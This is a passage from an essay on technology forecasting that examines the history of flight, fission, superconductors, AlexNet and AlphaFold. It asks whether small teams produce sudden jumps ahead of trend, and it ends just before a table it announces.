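In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a lecture to engineers that September, Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into three parts: wings, engines, and balancing and steering. He thought others had largely solved the first two. A machine weighing 8,000 pounds had already lifted itself off the ground, but nobody could balance or steer it.

He blamed a lack of practice. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides over five years, but the brothers estimated that these added up to only five hours in the air. A cyclist with five hours' practice, in bits of ten seconds, would not be considered safe in a crowded street. The Wrights therefore planned to learn control on gliders, which they could also fly as kites in a strong wind, and to add an engine last.

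Lilienthal had steered by shifting his body. The Wright brothers doubted that this would work on a larger machine, because the forces that tip the machine grow with the size of its wings while the pilot's weight stays the same. They twisted the wings instead, so that one side met the wind at a steeper angle than the other.

Twisting the wings worked well from the start, but they produced far less lift than they should have. According to Lilienthal's published tables, the 1900 glider should have carried a man in a 21-mile-an-hour wind with its wings tilted at 3 degrees. It needed nearly 20 degrees in a 25-mile-an-hour wind. The brothers had hoped for hours of practice that year but got about two minutes. In 1901 they almost doubled the wing area, but the lift again fell short. They also found that the more steeply angled wing could slow down and drop, turning the glider the wrong way.

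The Wright brothers went home discouraged. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's recollection that he had predicted men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". In a 1908 speech in Paris he said he had predicted 50 years, and Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand. All three versions were badly wrong, since the brothers flew in 1903.

Wilbur explained that he had looked at the time and money spent, the progress made and the distance still to go. He had extrapolated his own rate of progress, which was slow largely because of errors in the published data that the brothers could correct.

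That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and two instruments for measuring the forces on model wings. They tested nearly 50 shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5 degrees, which makes roughly 900 measurements. The existing data were poor even for the simplest case, a flat square plate facing the wind, for which recognised authorities gave figures that differed by 50%.

One of the brothers' own results looked impossible. The wind seemed to press harder on a square plate tilted at 30 degrees than on one tilted at 45. To check this, they attached two plates to a weathervane at 80 degrees to each other. If the measurement was right, the vane would swing out of line with the wind until one plate stood at about 30 degrees and the other at about 50, and it did.

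With the new tables, the brothers designed a glider that made nearly 1,000 flights in September and October 1902. A movable rudder, used together with the twisting of the wings, stopped it from turning the wrong way. Most motor manufacturers said they were too busy to supply an engine, so the brothers and Taylor built one themselves and had it running on a test block within six weeks. Designing the propellers took months of argument because nobody had a usable theory of them. The finished propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had achieved.

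### Langley's better engine

Flight did have a measurable trend behind it. Chanute, introducing Wilbur's lecture, said that engineers had long regarded the weight of engines as the great obstacle. He gave figures for how fast it had fallen, and the two machines of 1903 can be set beside them:

| Engine | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|
| Lightest steam engine, about 1886 | 60 |
| Steam engine, 1901 | 10 |
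| Gas engine, 1901 | 12.5 to 15 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | up to 17 |
| Samuel Langley's engine, 1903 | 2.4 |

The last two figures are each engine's weight divided by its power, using the Wrights' 200-pound limit and the 12 horsepower their engine could sustain. The weight per horsepower of steam engines had fallen by about 11% a year. Anyone following that trend in 1901 could have concluded that flight was becoming possible, as Chanute cautiously did. But the trend would not have helped them predict that the Wrights would fly first, because Langley's engine produced about seven times as much power per pound as the Wrights'.

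Langley, an astronomer, headed the Smithsonian Institution. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome*, he flew an unmanned steam-driven model three-quarters of a mile in 1896 and received a government grant two years later to build a machine that could carry a person. Grinder and Cooper put his total spending at 70 times the Wrights'. His assistant, Charles Manly, tried to fly the machine from a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903, but it fell into the river both times.

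Manly blamed the launching gear, which seems to have caught on the machine in both trials. The army's observer agreed, so Langley's design never had a proper test in free flight. But Langley's method made any accident a serious setback, because every trial put months of work at risk. He had also gone straight from unmanned models to a full-sized machine whose pilot had no practice in the air, while the Wrights had by then made more than a thousand glides.

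Langley's project, like the Wright brothers', depended mainly on two men and a workshop, though the comparison is sometimes told as a small team beating a large one. His extra money paid for a superb engine but gave him no way to learn balance and steering, for which nobody had a numerical measure of progress.

In January 1904, less than three weeks after the Wrights flew, the army's observer, Major Montgomery Macomb, reported that a practical machine would probably take years of further work by experts. His forecast was reasonable, because the Wrights needed almost two more years to make a machine that could turn safely.

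### Newcomb's argument from size

The most careful case against flight, *Is the Airship Coming?*, appeared in the same month as Wilbur's lecture. In it Newcomb, one of the most eminent astronomers of his time, compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area, so smaller machines have the advantage. He concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer, that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would require a new metal or a new force.

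The rule about size is correct. The Wrights had seen its effect as boys, when each larger copy of a toy helicopter flew worse than the last. The rule implies that flight gets harder as machines grow, but it doesn't give the size at which flight becomes impossible. Lilienthal had already shown that wings could carry a man, and engines were becoming light enough for powered flight. Newcomb seems to have reasoned from general principles about a question that existing experiments could largely answer.

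He also thought any engine failure would be fatal because the machine would fall out of the air. But the Wrights often stopped the engine on purpose at height and glided down to land.

Newcomb's historical argument holds up better. He wrote that people who say past wonders make anything possible forget that most of the great inventions of the 19th century were things nobody had been trying to imagine, while problems people had worked on for centuries, such as flight, remained unsolved. He expected the 20th century to advance along lines that no one could anticipate, which was a fair forecast except about flight, his main example. In *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, about a long-distance flight of 1911, Scientific American recalled that Newcomb had considered it practically proven that flying long distances by known means was impossible.

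### A very short flight and a long wait

On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights in North Carolina. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds against a strong wind. By most simple measures, this was not a jump over earlier flights. Langley's unmanned model had gone more than four times as far, and Lilienthal had landed more than 1,000 feet from where he started. The Wrights' own glider had stayed up for over a minute that autumn.

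The flights were the first in which an engine lifted a person, the machine flew level under control, and it landed intact. A chart of distances or durations would not have shown this combination. By October 1905, according to American Heritage, the brothers could stay up for half an hour at a time, about 30 times as long as in their best flight of 1903.

Very few people noticed the Wrights' flights. In 1904 the Wrights invited the Dayton newspapers to their first trial near the city. About a dozen reporters came and saw the machine run off the end of its track without rising. The next day it covered 60 feet. The brothers later made flights of several minutes, but the reporters knew airships had flown for longer and did not see why a machine without a gas bag was different.

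The brothers stopped flying in October 1905, as crowds began to gather, and spent the next two years building machines and looking for buyers. They had also applied for a patent, which they received in 1906. WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation* reports that this dismayed Chanute, who criticised them for learning from an open community and then refusing to share.

The Wright brothers flew in public in 1908, and Meyer dates the start of a new manufacturing industry from that year's exhibitions. The United States government wanted a machine that could carry two men for 125 miles at 40 miles an hour. Getting from the first flight to a useful product had taken nearly five years, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic took another eleven. Someone who knew about the 1903 flights would have had ample warning, but most people who heard of them didn't believe the reports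 or didn't think the flights mattered.

### From "moonshine" to a split nucleus

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the reactions he knew, because nearly all the particles that experimenters fired at atoms missed, and the process used far more energy than it released.

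Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own later account, he was crossing a street when he thought of a way around the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction would spread by itself. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

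Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. Over the next few years he tested several without success, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any point in keeping the patent. That week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper on uranium, the element he needed.

Hahn and Strassmann had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Their equipment fitted on a few tables. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany that summer, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing tens of millions of times as much energy per atom as a chemical reaction. Szilard soon cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

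Others could have found fission earlier. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium in 1934 and thought it had made new, heavier elements. That year the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that the nucleus might instead have broken into large pieces. She did not do the experiment herself, and nobody else followed up her suggestion for four years. One would expect this kind of delay in a small field.

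### Fermi's ten per cent and the multiplication factor

Laboratories in Europe and America confirmed fission within weeks of the news, and physicists published about a hundred papers on it by the end of 1939. It was less clear whether fission could produce a chain reaction. Fermi, by then in New York, called this a remote possibility and put the chance at ten per cent. Szilard recalled that Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi disagreed, saying that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

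In hindsight the estimate was low, but it was reasonable before anyone had measured how many neutrons a splitting nucleus gives off. In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn made that measurement at Columbia University, using radium Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. They found about two neutrons per fission. A group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie also found that fission released extra neutrons.

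Two neutrons per fission are not automatically enough, because many escape or end up in atoms that don't split. Physicists describe the outcome by the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Starting from N neutrons, the number after n generations is

N × kⁿ

Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. After 1,000 generations, there will be on average fewer than one neutron if k is 0.99, and about 21 million if k is 1.01. A 2% difference in k, which can come from the quality of the materials or the size of the pile, therefore decides whether the reaction dies out or grows until something stops it.

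This explains why fission could surprise outsiders without surprising the people working on it. Outsiders watching for atomic power could not tell a k of 0.5 from a k of 0.99, since neither produces any. Fermi's team could follow its progress by measuring k in small test piles. The first lattice of uranium and graphite, in 1941, gave a k of about 0.87. By the summer of 1942, purer materials and a better arrangement had raised k for a very large pile to just above 1.

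The full-sized pile, built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground, contained about 350 tonnes of graphite and more than 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. As workers added each layer, the team measured the neutrons and extrapolated the curve to predict which layer would be enough to sustain a chain reaction. On 2 December 1942 the pile reached a k of about 1.0006 and produced half a watt. Fermi's forecast was an excellent example of trend extrapolation, but it relied on a quantity that only a few dozen people in the world were tracking.

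### The project that delivered the bomb

The atomic bomb also depended at first on very few people. Early estimates suggested it would need tonnes of uranium, too much for an aircraft to carry. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that about a pound might be enough if it were pure uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most easily. The true figure is far higher, but still small enough for a bomb. Their memorandum of a few pages helped to persuade the British government to take the idea seriously.

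Separating that much uranium-235 required a far larger effort. In 1939 Niels Bohr said it couldn't be done without turning the whole country into a factory. Edward Teller recalled that when Bohr later saw the American plants, he said the Americans had done just that. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making.

Grace measures explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of the material. Over about a thousand years this figure had risen from around 0.5 to 2, and in 1945 it rose to about 4,500. This is the jump that AI Impacts' survey put at about 7,000 years.

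However, Grace found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction, though the estimates are very uncertain. She mentions four features that might explain the size of the jump in power: a newly discovered source of energy, a sharp increase in spending, a threshold below which nothing happens, and the fact that people understood the possibility only after it was already worth a huge effort. All four were present, so the case cannot show which mattered most.

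Fission is mixed evidence in the dispute over small groups. A handful of people had each of the decisive ideas: Szilard's chain reaction, the discovery of fission in Berlin, and the critical-mass calculation in Birmingham. But none of them could have built a bomb themselves. Someone tracking industrial totals might have noticed the factories around 1943, but would have seen nothing in 1939, when the important facts became known.

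### How the physicists kept quiet

In February 1939, before any government had asked for secrecy, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie proposing that physicists withhold results on neutrons from fission, in case Germany used them. Fermi thought this went against the habits of science but agreed to go along with the majority. The Paris group refused and published its results in March and April, after which the Americans saw no reason to delay publishing their own.

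The second attempt at secrecy worked. In 1940 Fermi's group found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a pile, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the result. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, organised a voluntary scheme in which journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Authors agreed to delay publication, in some cases until after the war.

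In Germany, Walther Bothe also measured graphite, probably with an impure sample, and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Fermi's figure would have exposed the mistake. The German project turned to heavy water, which was very scarce, and historians disagree about how much this delayed the work.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked in foreign journals for responses to his own work and found that papers on fission had almost disappeared. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Because the research had become secret, a count of publications would have suggested that the field was declining when it was growing fastest.

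### Two physicists and a neglected ceramic

Superconductors work only when very cold. Grace traces the record for the highest working temperature from mercury in 1911, which had to be cooled to 4.2 kelvin (about −269°C). Better materials slowly raised the record. A 1957 theory explained superconductivity so well that it won a Nobel Prize, and physicists took it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. From 1973 the record stood at 23 kelvin, and many physicists had moved on to other subjects.

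Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller worked at IBM's research laboratory near Zurich. Müller was an IBM Fellow, a senior position that left him free to choose his own research, so the two needed no special budget and told few people what they were doing. They suspected that certain metal oxides might bind electrons together unusually strongly. Most researchers looked for superconductors among metals and alloys, since oxides are ceramics and usually conduct poorly or not at all. A few oxides superconducted, but only below about 14 kelvin.

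From 1983 Bednorz and Müller tried compounds containing nickel, without success. In late 1985 Bednorz came across a paper by French chemists in Caen on an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. The chemists had found that it conducted like a metal, but they were studying it for other uses and had measured it only down to about −100 °C. Bednorz and Müller cooled the oxide much further, and in January 1986 its resistance began to fall steeply at around 35 kelvin (−238 °C).

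Other researchers had announced high-temperature superconductors before and had to withdraw the claims, so Bednorz and Müller cautiously began the title of their paper with the word "Possible". The paper appeared in a German journal in September 1986 and at first attracted little attention. By the end of the year a group in Tokyo had confirmed the result, and other researchers began rushing into the field.

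Early in 1987 Maw-Kuen Wu in Alabama and Paul Chu in Houston, with their students, replaced the lanthanum in the previous year's material with yttrium. The new material superconducted at 93 kelvin, about 58 kelvin higher than the old one. That gain is the 140-year jump in AI Impacts' survey. It also meant that the material could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 kelvin.

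In March nearly 2,000 physicists crowded into a meeting in New York where speakers reported new results until after three in the morning. Bednorz and Müller received the Nobel Prize that October. Grace notes that by 1988 the record temperature for superconductivity had reached about 125 kelvin.

The largest jump therefore came after more researchers had started to join the field. Two people found the new kind of material, but its first example was close to the old trend. Other small teams made the record-breaking version by trying variations as soon as they believed the result. This partly conflicts with the idea that crowding makes progress smooth, because when many researchers suddenly start working on an unexplored class of materials, they can make many years' progress within months.

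Other researchers could also join the superconductor work easily. A laboratory with a furnace, common chemicals and liquid helium could repeat the experiment in days, and physicists with nuclear equipment could check fission almost as fast. Repeating the Wrights' flights took longer because it required an aircraft, a field and months of learning to fly. Practical use of the ceramic superconductors took much longer because they are brittle and hard to make into wire. Most hospital MRI scanners still use metal superconductors cooled with liquid helium.

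### The groups that nobody writes about

All three cases are famous because they succeeded. A collection of such cases could at best show how often breakthroughs came from small groups, but a forecaster wants to know how often a small group with an unusual idea produces a breakthrough. If three such groups succeeded out of 300, the rate is 1%, but if there were 30,000 groups, it is 0.01%. The histories of the three successful groups would be the same in either case, so a forecaster can't estimate the rate from them.

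Flight, nuclear fission and superconductors were chosen because few people worked on them at the start, so they can't show that most breakthroughs begin with small groups. Someone arguing the opposite could choose three breakthroughs from large industrial laboratories. Finding out how most breakthroughs begin would require a sample that wasn't selected by group size.

Failed attempts at flight are better documented than failures in most subjects, because the pioneers of flight published and several of their failures were public. Maxim, Ader, Lilienthal, Pilcher and Langley all left records, but they had money, government backing or wide reputations. An unknown mechanic who built a bad glider and gave up would have left nothing for a historian to find. Such people are the proper comparison for the Wright brothers, who before 1903 were two bicycle makers.

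The sceptics in these stories are selected too. Writers still quote Newcomb and Rutherford because events proved them wrong. In the article they quote, Newcomb also mentions an expedition that Congress had sent to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Scientists called the idea absurd, enthusiasts ridiculed them for it, and the scientists were right. Hardly anyone collects correct dismissals like this, so a list of famous errors doesn't show how often experts are wrong when they say something can't be done.

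Memoirs also distort these stories. Wilbur gloomily predicted that people would not fly within a lifetime, but his brother later remembered him saying a thousand years. The story of Szilard at the kerb comes from Szilard himself, who told it long afterwards. People who turned out to be right have good reason to remember their doubts as deeper and their insights as more sudden than they were.

Near misses are even harder to count. Noddack's suggestion is well known only because Hahn and Strassmann later found the barium. If nobody had cooled the ceramic from Caen, the French chemists' paper would be an ordinary report on an oxide that conducts electricity, and no one would know that they had missed a discovery.

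## Image recognition and protein structure: small groups measured against a public score

Image recognition and protein structure prediction each had a public contest that began before the breakthrough and continued after it, so readers can check the earlier trend, the size of the advance and how quickly other groups caught up. The early aircraft builders had no common test, and historians have had to work out afterwards how far each had got.

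### Neural networks before 2012

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. By 1971 most of the field preferred to write rules by hand, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer. Interest revived in the 1980s. Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, developed convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image, and by the late 1990s banks were using them to read cheques.

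Neural networks then went out of fashion again. They were slow and difficult to train, and on the small datasets of the time other methods often did as well and had a clearer mathematical theory. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, began funding a programme led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among its members. The programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year. As late as 2012, LeCun withdrew his work from a leading computer vision conference, complaining that its reviewers did not understand neural networks well enough to judge it.

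Few people were working on deep neural networks, but many were working on computer vision, and several companies had computer vision research groups.

### AlexNet

ImageNet, released in 2009, contains more than 14 million photographs. People recruited online sorted them into over 20,000 categories. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the yearly ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million of the photographs, in 1,000 categories. A program got five guesses for each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

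The winners had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Their programs measured hand-designed features, such as patterns of edges and textures, then trained a fairly simple classifier on those measurements.

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet contest with a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, that had 60 million parameters and learned its own features from the pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' paper on the contest, lists AlexNet's error rate as 16.4%. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the contest would have shown no progress that year without AlexNet.

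Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, on two Nvidia graphics cards that cost around $500 each. Training took five to six days, during which the two cards could have performed at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a ten-millionth of the training compute of GPT-4.

### Graphics cards built for games

A graphics chip draws a scene in a video game by doing the same few calculations for millions of pixels at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, which a chip can also do in many pieces at the same time. Spending by people who wanted better-looking games had therefore funded years of improvement in hardware that happened to suit neural networks. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made graphics chips much easier to program for other purposes. Two years later, researchers at Stanford reported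 that a graphics chip could train some networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

The hardware trend was necessary for AlexNet. If its graphics cards were 50 times as fast as an ordinary processor, the training run would have taken about nine months without them, and the team could hardly have tried different designs.

Anyone could buy graphics cards. Russakovsky and colleagues report that a University of Amsterdam team used a graphics chip in the 2011 ImageNet contest to train a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The team won the object-location part of the contest, but its error rate in naming objects was 31.0%. A forecaster could have extrapolated how much arithmetic $1,000 would buy in 2012, but that would not have shown which existing method would benefit most.

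Looking for the largest computers would not have helped either. In June 2012 a group at Google described a neural network that it had trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. The network became famous for learning to detect cats from unlabelled video stills. The Toronto team had far less hardware, but its chips suited the task and it trained its network on labelled pictures.

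Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in their paper that their results could be improved simply by waiting for faster graphics chips and larger datasets. This forecast extrapolated from trends and proved right, but it made sense only to someone who already believed in the method.

AlexNet also had a forerunner. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained convolutional networks on graphics chips and won a contest in recognising traffic signs, with fewer errors than people made. This fits Christiano's argument, which predicts that a weaker or narrower version comes first. An attentive observer could have taken the result as a warning, but most vision researchers seem not to have, perhaps because traffic signs are much more uniform than ordinary photographs. Manning's *The AlexNet Moment*, a book chapter, describes the AI community as stunned by the 2012 result.

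### How quickly others switched

The contest attracted 21 teams in its first three years combined, then 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. The great majority of the 2013 teams used deep convolutional networks. A group at Oxford had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012 with the older methods, and came second in 2014 with 7.3%, using a deep network.

Hinton and his students soon formed a company and auctioned it in December 2012, and Google bought it for $44 million. But small teams could still win the competition. The 2013 winner, a start-up called Clarifai, listed only one contributor, Matthew Zeiler.

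| Contest | Winner's error rate | Reduction since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 37% in two years |

The improvements of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining errors than AlexNet had. By this measure, AlexNet looks more like the first year of a faster trend than a single leap. Grace found the same pattern in most of the technologies whose pace of progress changed sharply. The faster progress came when the field was crowded, and it mostly consisted of improvements to AlexNet's basic design.

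A trained person gets about 5% of answers wrong on the ImageNet task. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, AlexNet was the first entrant to do better than a beginner. Microsoft's ResNet, the 2015 winner, was the first to beat a trained person, three years after AlexNet.

### Three, four or six years ahead

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of trend, short of the ten that count as substantial. The figure depends on how one expects error rates to fall. If they fall by a constant number of percentage points a year, the earlier pace was 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points, and AlexNet was

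(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

ahead, where the 1 is the year that passed between the two contests. The other two figures come from replacing the error rate with its logarithm, which gives four years, or with its reciprocal, which gives six. AI Impacts considers both more plausible than a straight line, because going from 50% errors to 49% is easier than halving an error rate of 2%.

All three figures depend on a trend based on two data points. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the same calculations would put AlexNet about 8, 10 and 14 years ahead, and it would count as a substantial discontinuity on two of the three scales. One good or bad entry could easily make a difference of 1.2 points in a contest that had only four teams that year.

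AI Impacts' finding is weak evidence that progress was smooth, though it does show that AlexNet was not decades ahead of its rivals. Image recognition is older than the ImageNet contest (a similar contest, Pascal VOC, began in 2005), but the earlier programs worked on different pictures, so nobody can simply add their results to the ImageNet curve.

### How CASP scores a protein

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. It folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Researchers had been trying to calculate the shape from the sequence for about half a century.

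By the early 1990s several groups thought they were making rapid progress, but some had been predicting protein structures they already knew. A group led by John Moult therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have found but not published, or are about to find. They send the sequences to the competitors, who usually have three weeks to return their predictions. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures without knowing which team made each one.

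The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and count the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

If 40% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 70. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that a score around 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. A perfect 100 is very unlikely because laboratory measurements also have errors.

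The best median score rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, and stayed near 60 for more than a decade. Competitors did much better on proteins with known relatives, whose structures they could copy and adjust. On the hardest proteins, which have no such relatives, the best predictions scored only around 40 before 2018.

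### AlphaFold in 2018

Progress resumed with an old idea about evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing the sequences of many related proteins can show which parts are close together. From about 2010, better statistical methods made this work fairly well. Around 2016, Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago showed that deep neural networks could extract much more from the same data.

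DeepMind, an AI company owned by Alphabet, first entered CASP in 2018 and won with a program called AlphaFold. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives its total score as 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the next group. Each total is the sum of how far a group's predictions scored above the average for each protein. But AlphaFold had the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins, and Lupas and colleagues call its performance "more incremental than transformational".

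Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered a program of his own, estimates in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that on the hardest proteins AlphaFold made about 1.8 times the average progress between contests from 2012 to 2016. That put it less than two years ahead of the trend. He still calls this an anomalous leap, but warns that his trend is based on very few contests.

He estimates that DeepMind's team had about ten researchers and that the academic field had dozens of groups with perhaps a few hundred people. The team's main idea was to predict the probability of each possible distance between two amino acids, then bend the chain into the shape that best fitted those probabilities. The team discovered only halfway through the contest that a simple method of bending the chain worked as well as its more complicated ones.

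Rival groups already had most of the ingredients. A few weeks before the results, Xu had published a method that also predicted distances. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had a much better program for folding the chain. AlQuraishi thinks the two combined might have rivalled AlphaFold, but the groups kept their work secret from one another until each contest ended. He attributes about half of AlphaFold's gain to simple ideas and half to excellent engineering.

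### The result of 2020

AlQuraishi also wrote in 2018 that, if the trend continued, programs would get the overall shape of most proteins right in about four years, although he saw no strong reason to expect it to continue. Privately, he did not expect programs to get the details right too until the late 2020s.

DeepMind entered a redesigned program, AlphaFold 2, in 2020. Its median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest proteins. Other groups did better on only four of the 96 proteins and parts of proteins that the assessors scored. When the anonymous predictions came in, the assessor Nick Grishin remarked that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check, because they had spent almost ten years trying to work out the structure of one protein from their own laboratory data. They did so easily once they used AlphaFold 2's prediction as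 a starting point.

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi checks his forecast against the result. He had expected a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, and thought the second-best group was roughly on course for that. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms. His extrapolation was fairly good for the rest of the field, but AlphaFold 2 reached its accuracy most of a decade earlier than he had extrapolated.

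The team had grown but was still small. DeepMind (2020) named at least 19 members in its conference slides and thanked many others in the company. AlphaFold 2's training run was not unusually large. AlQuraishi reports that it used 128 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for several weeks. At full speed for three weeks, these could have performed at most about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used that year to train GPT-3, its largest language model. AlphaFold 2 therefore used at most about 20,000 times AlexNet's training compute, whereas eight years of growth at 4.1-fold a year would have multiplied it by about 80,000.

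The cost of the final training run excludes most of what the project spent, including money for salaries, failed designs and several years of experiments. It also excludes the cost of the data. DeepMind trained its program on a public archive of more than 100,000 protein structures, and Lupas and colleagues estimate the public investment in such data at many billions of dollars.

### A neglected field or an unforeseeable idea

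Christiano expects large jumps mainly in fields where success would earn little at first, and protein structure prediction was such a field in 2018. Drug companies were interested in proteins but spent almost nothing on new ways to predict their shapes. AlQuraishi blames this on poor management, but he also thinks even very good predictions would do little for drug development in the short term, because most of the cost comes at later stages. Academic groups had few professional software engineers and shared their results only every two years, so a well-organised newcomer could get ahead of them with mostly existing ideas, though by less than two years' progress. This seems enough to explain the 2018 result.

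It explains 2020 less well. By then everyone in the field knew that DeepMind was competing, and DeepMind had described its first method well enough for other groups to build on it successfully. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that by 2020 other groups had passed AlphaFold's 2018 level. The Chinese company Tencent had also entered the field, and several academic groups submitted predictions from Tencent's program as their own best answers. Other groups were catching up at the expected pace, but AlphaFold 2 was still far ahead of them.

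AlphaFold 2's main components were also public. AlQuraishi had published one of the first programs that trained every step together, from sequence to finished shape, instead of training one step and adding the rest. Attention, the mechanism AlphaFold 2 used to give some related sequences more weight than others, came from language models. Other researchers had developed networks that give the same answer however a molecule is rotated. But nobody outside DeepMind predicted how well these ideas would work together.

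Money only partly explains why DeepMind was the group that combined these ideas. AlQuraishi gives most weight to the people, and then to how they worked. They were experienced professionals with few other duties, and 18 of them shared first authorship of the team's contest abstract, whereas a young academic usually has to build a personal reputation. He also suggests that if the work had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would probably have published the same ideas one at a time. The curve would then have looked smoother, though the science would have been much the same.

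Part of the jump may also come from the contest's timing. DeepMind presumably had versions in 2019 that were better than its first program and worse than its second, but the public saw results only every two years. Whether progress inside the company had been gradual made no difference to the people who had to respond.

DeepMind's choice of problem was easier to foresee than its success. *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker* reports that Hassabis, the company's co-founder, was drawn to protein structure because it involved a huge search, had plenty of training data and came with a clear measure of success. Anyone looking for fields where a small, well-equipped team might suddenly pull ahead could look for the same three features. ImageNet had at least two of them in 2012. But many problems with plenty of data and a public score have presumably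 seen only gradual progress, and they attract less attention.

*Where to From Here?* reports that DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and nearly 250,000 predicted structures in mid-2021, and other groups could use the program soon afterward. By then, a group at the University of Washington had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. In the 2022 contest, more than 60 groups made large gains in predicting how several proteins fit together. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes*, the assessors' paper, credits these gains to AlphaFold 2 and similar methods. By 2024, the top three entries for single proteins all came from one academic laboratory, which had built on DeepMind's next version of AlphaFold.

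### The same event on different records

AlQuraishi disagrees with the journalists and scientists who called AlphaFold 2 the ImageNet moment of protein science. He thinks the nearest equivalent to AlexNet was Xu's 2016 work, which first showed what deep learning could do for proteins, and that AlphaFold 2 was more like achieving 2020's ImageNet accuracy in 2012.

The scores bear him out only if one picks a suitable stretch of the record. The best median score at CASP rose by about 13 points from 1994 to 2002 and hardly at all from 2002 to 2016. DeepMind's two entries then raised it by about 32 points in four years. The table applies AI Impacts' method to several versions of the earlier trend, treating each as a straight line and, for AlphaFold 2, counting from 2016:

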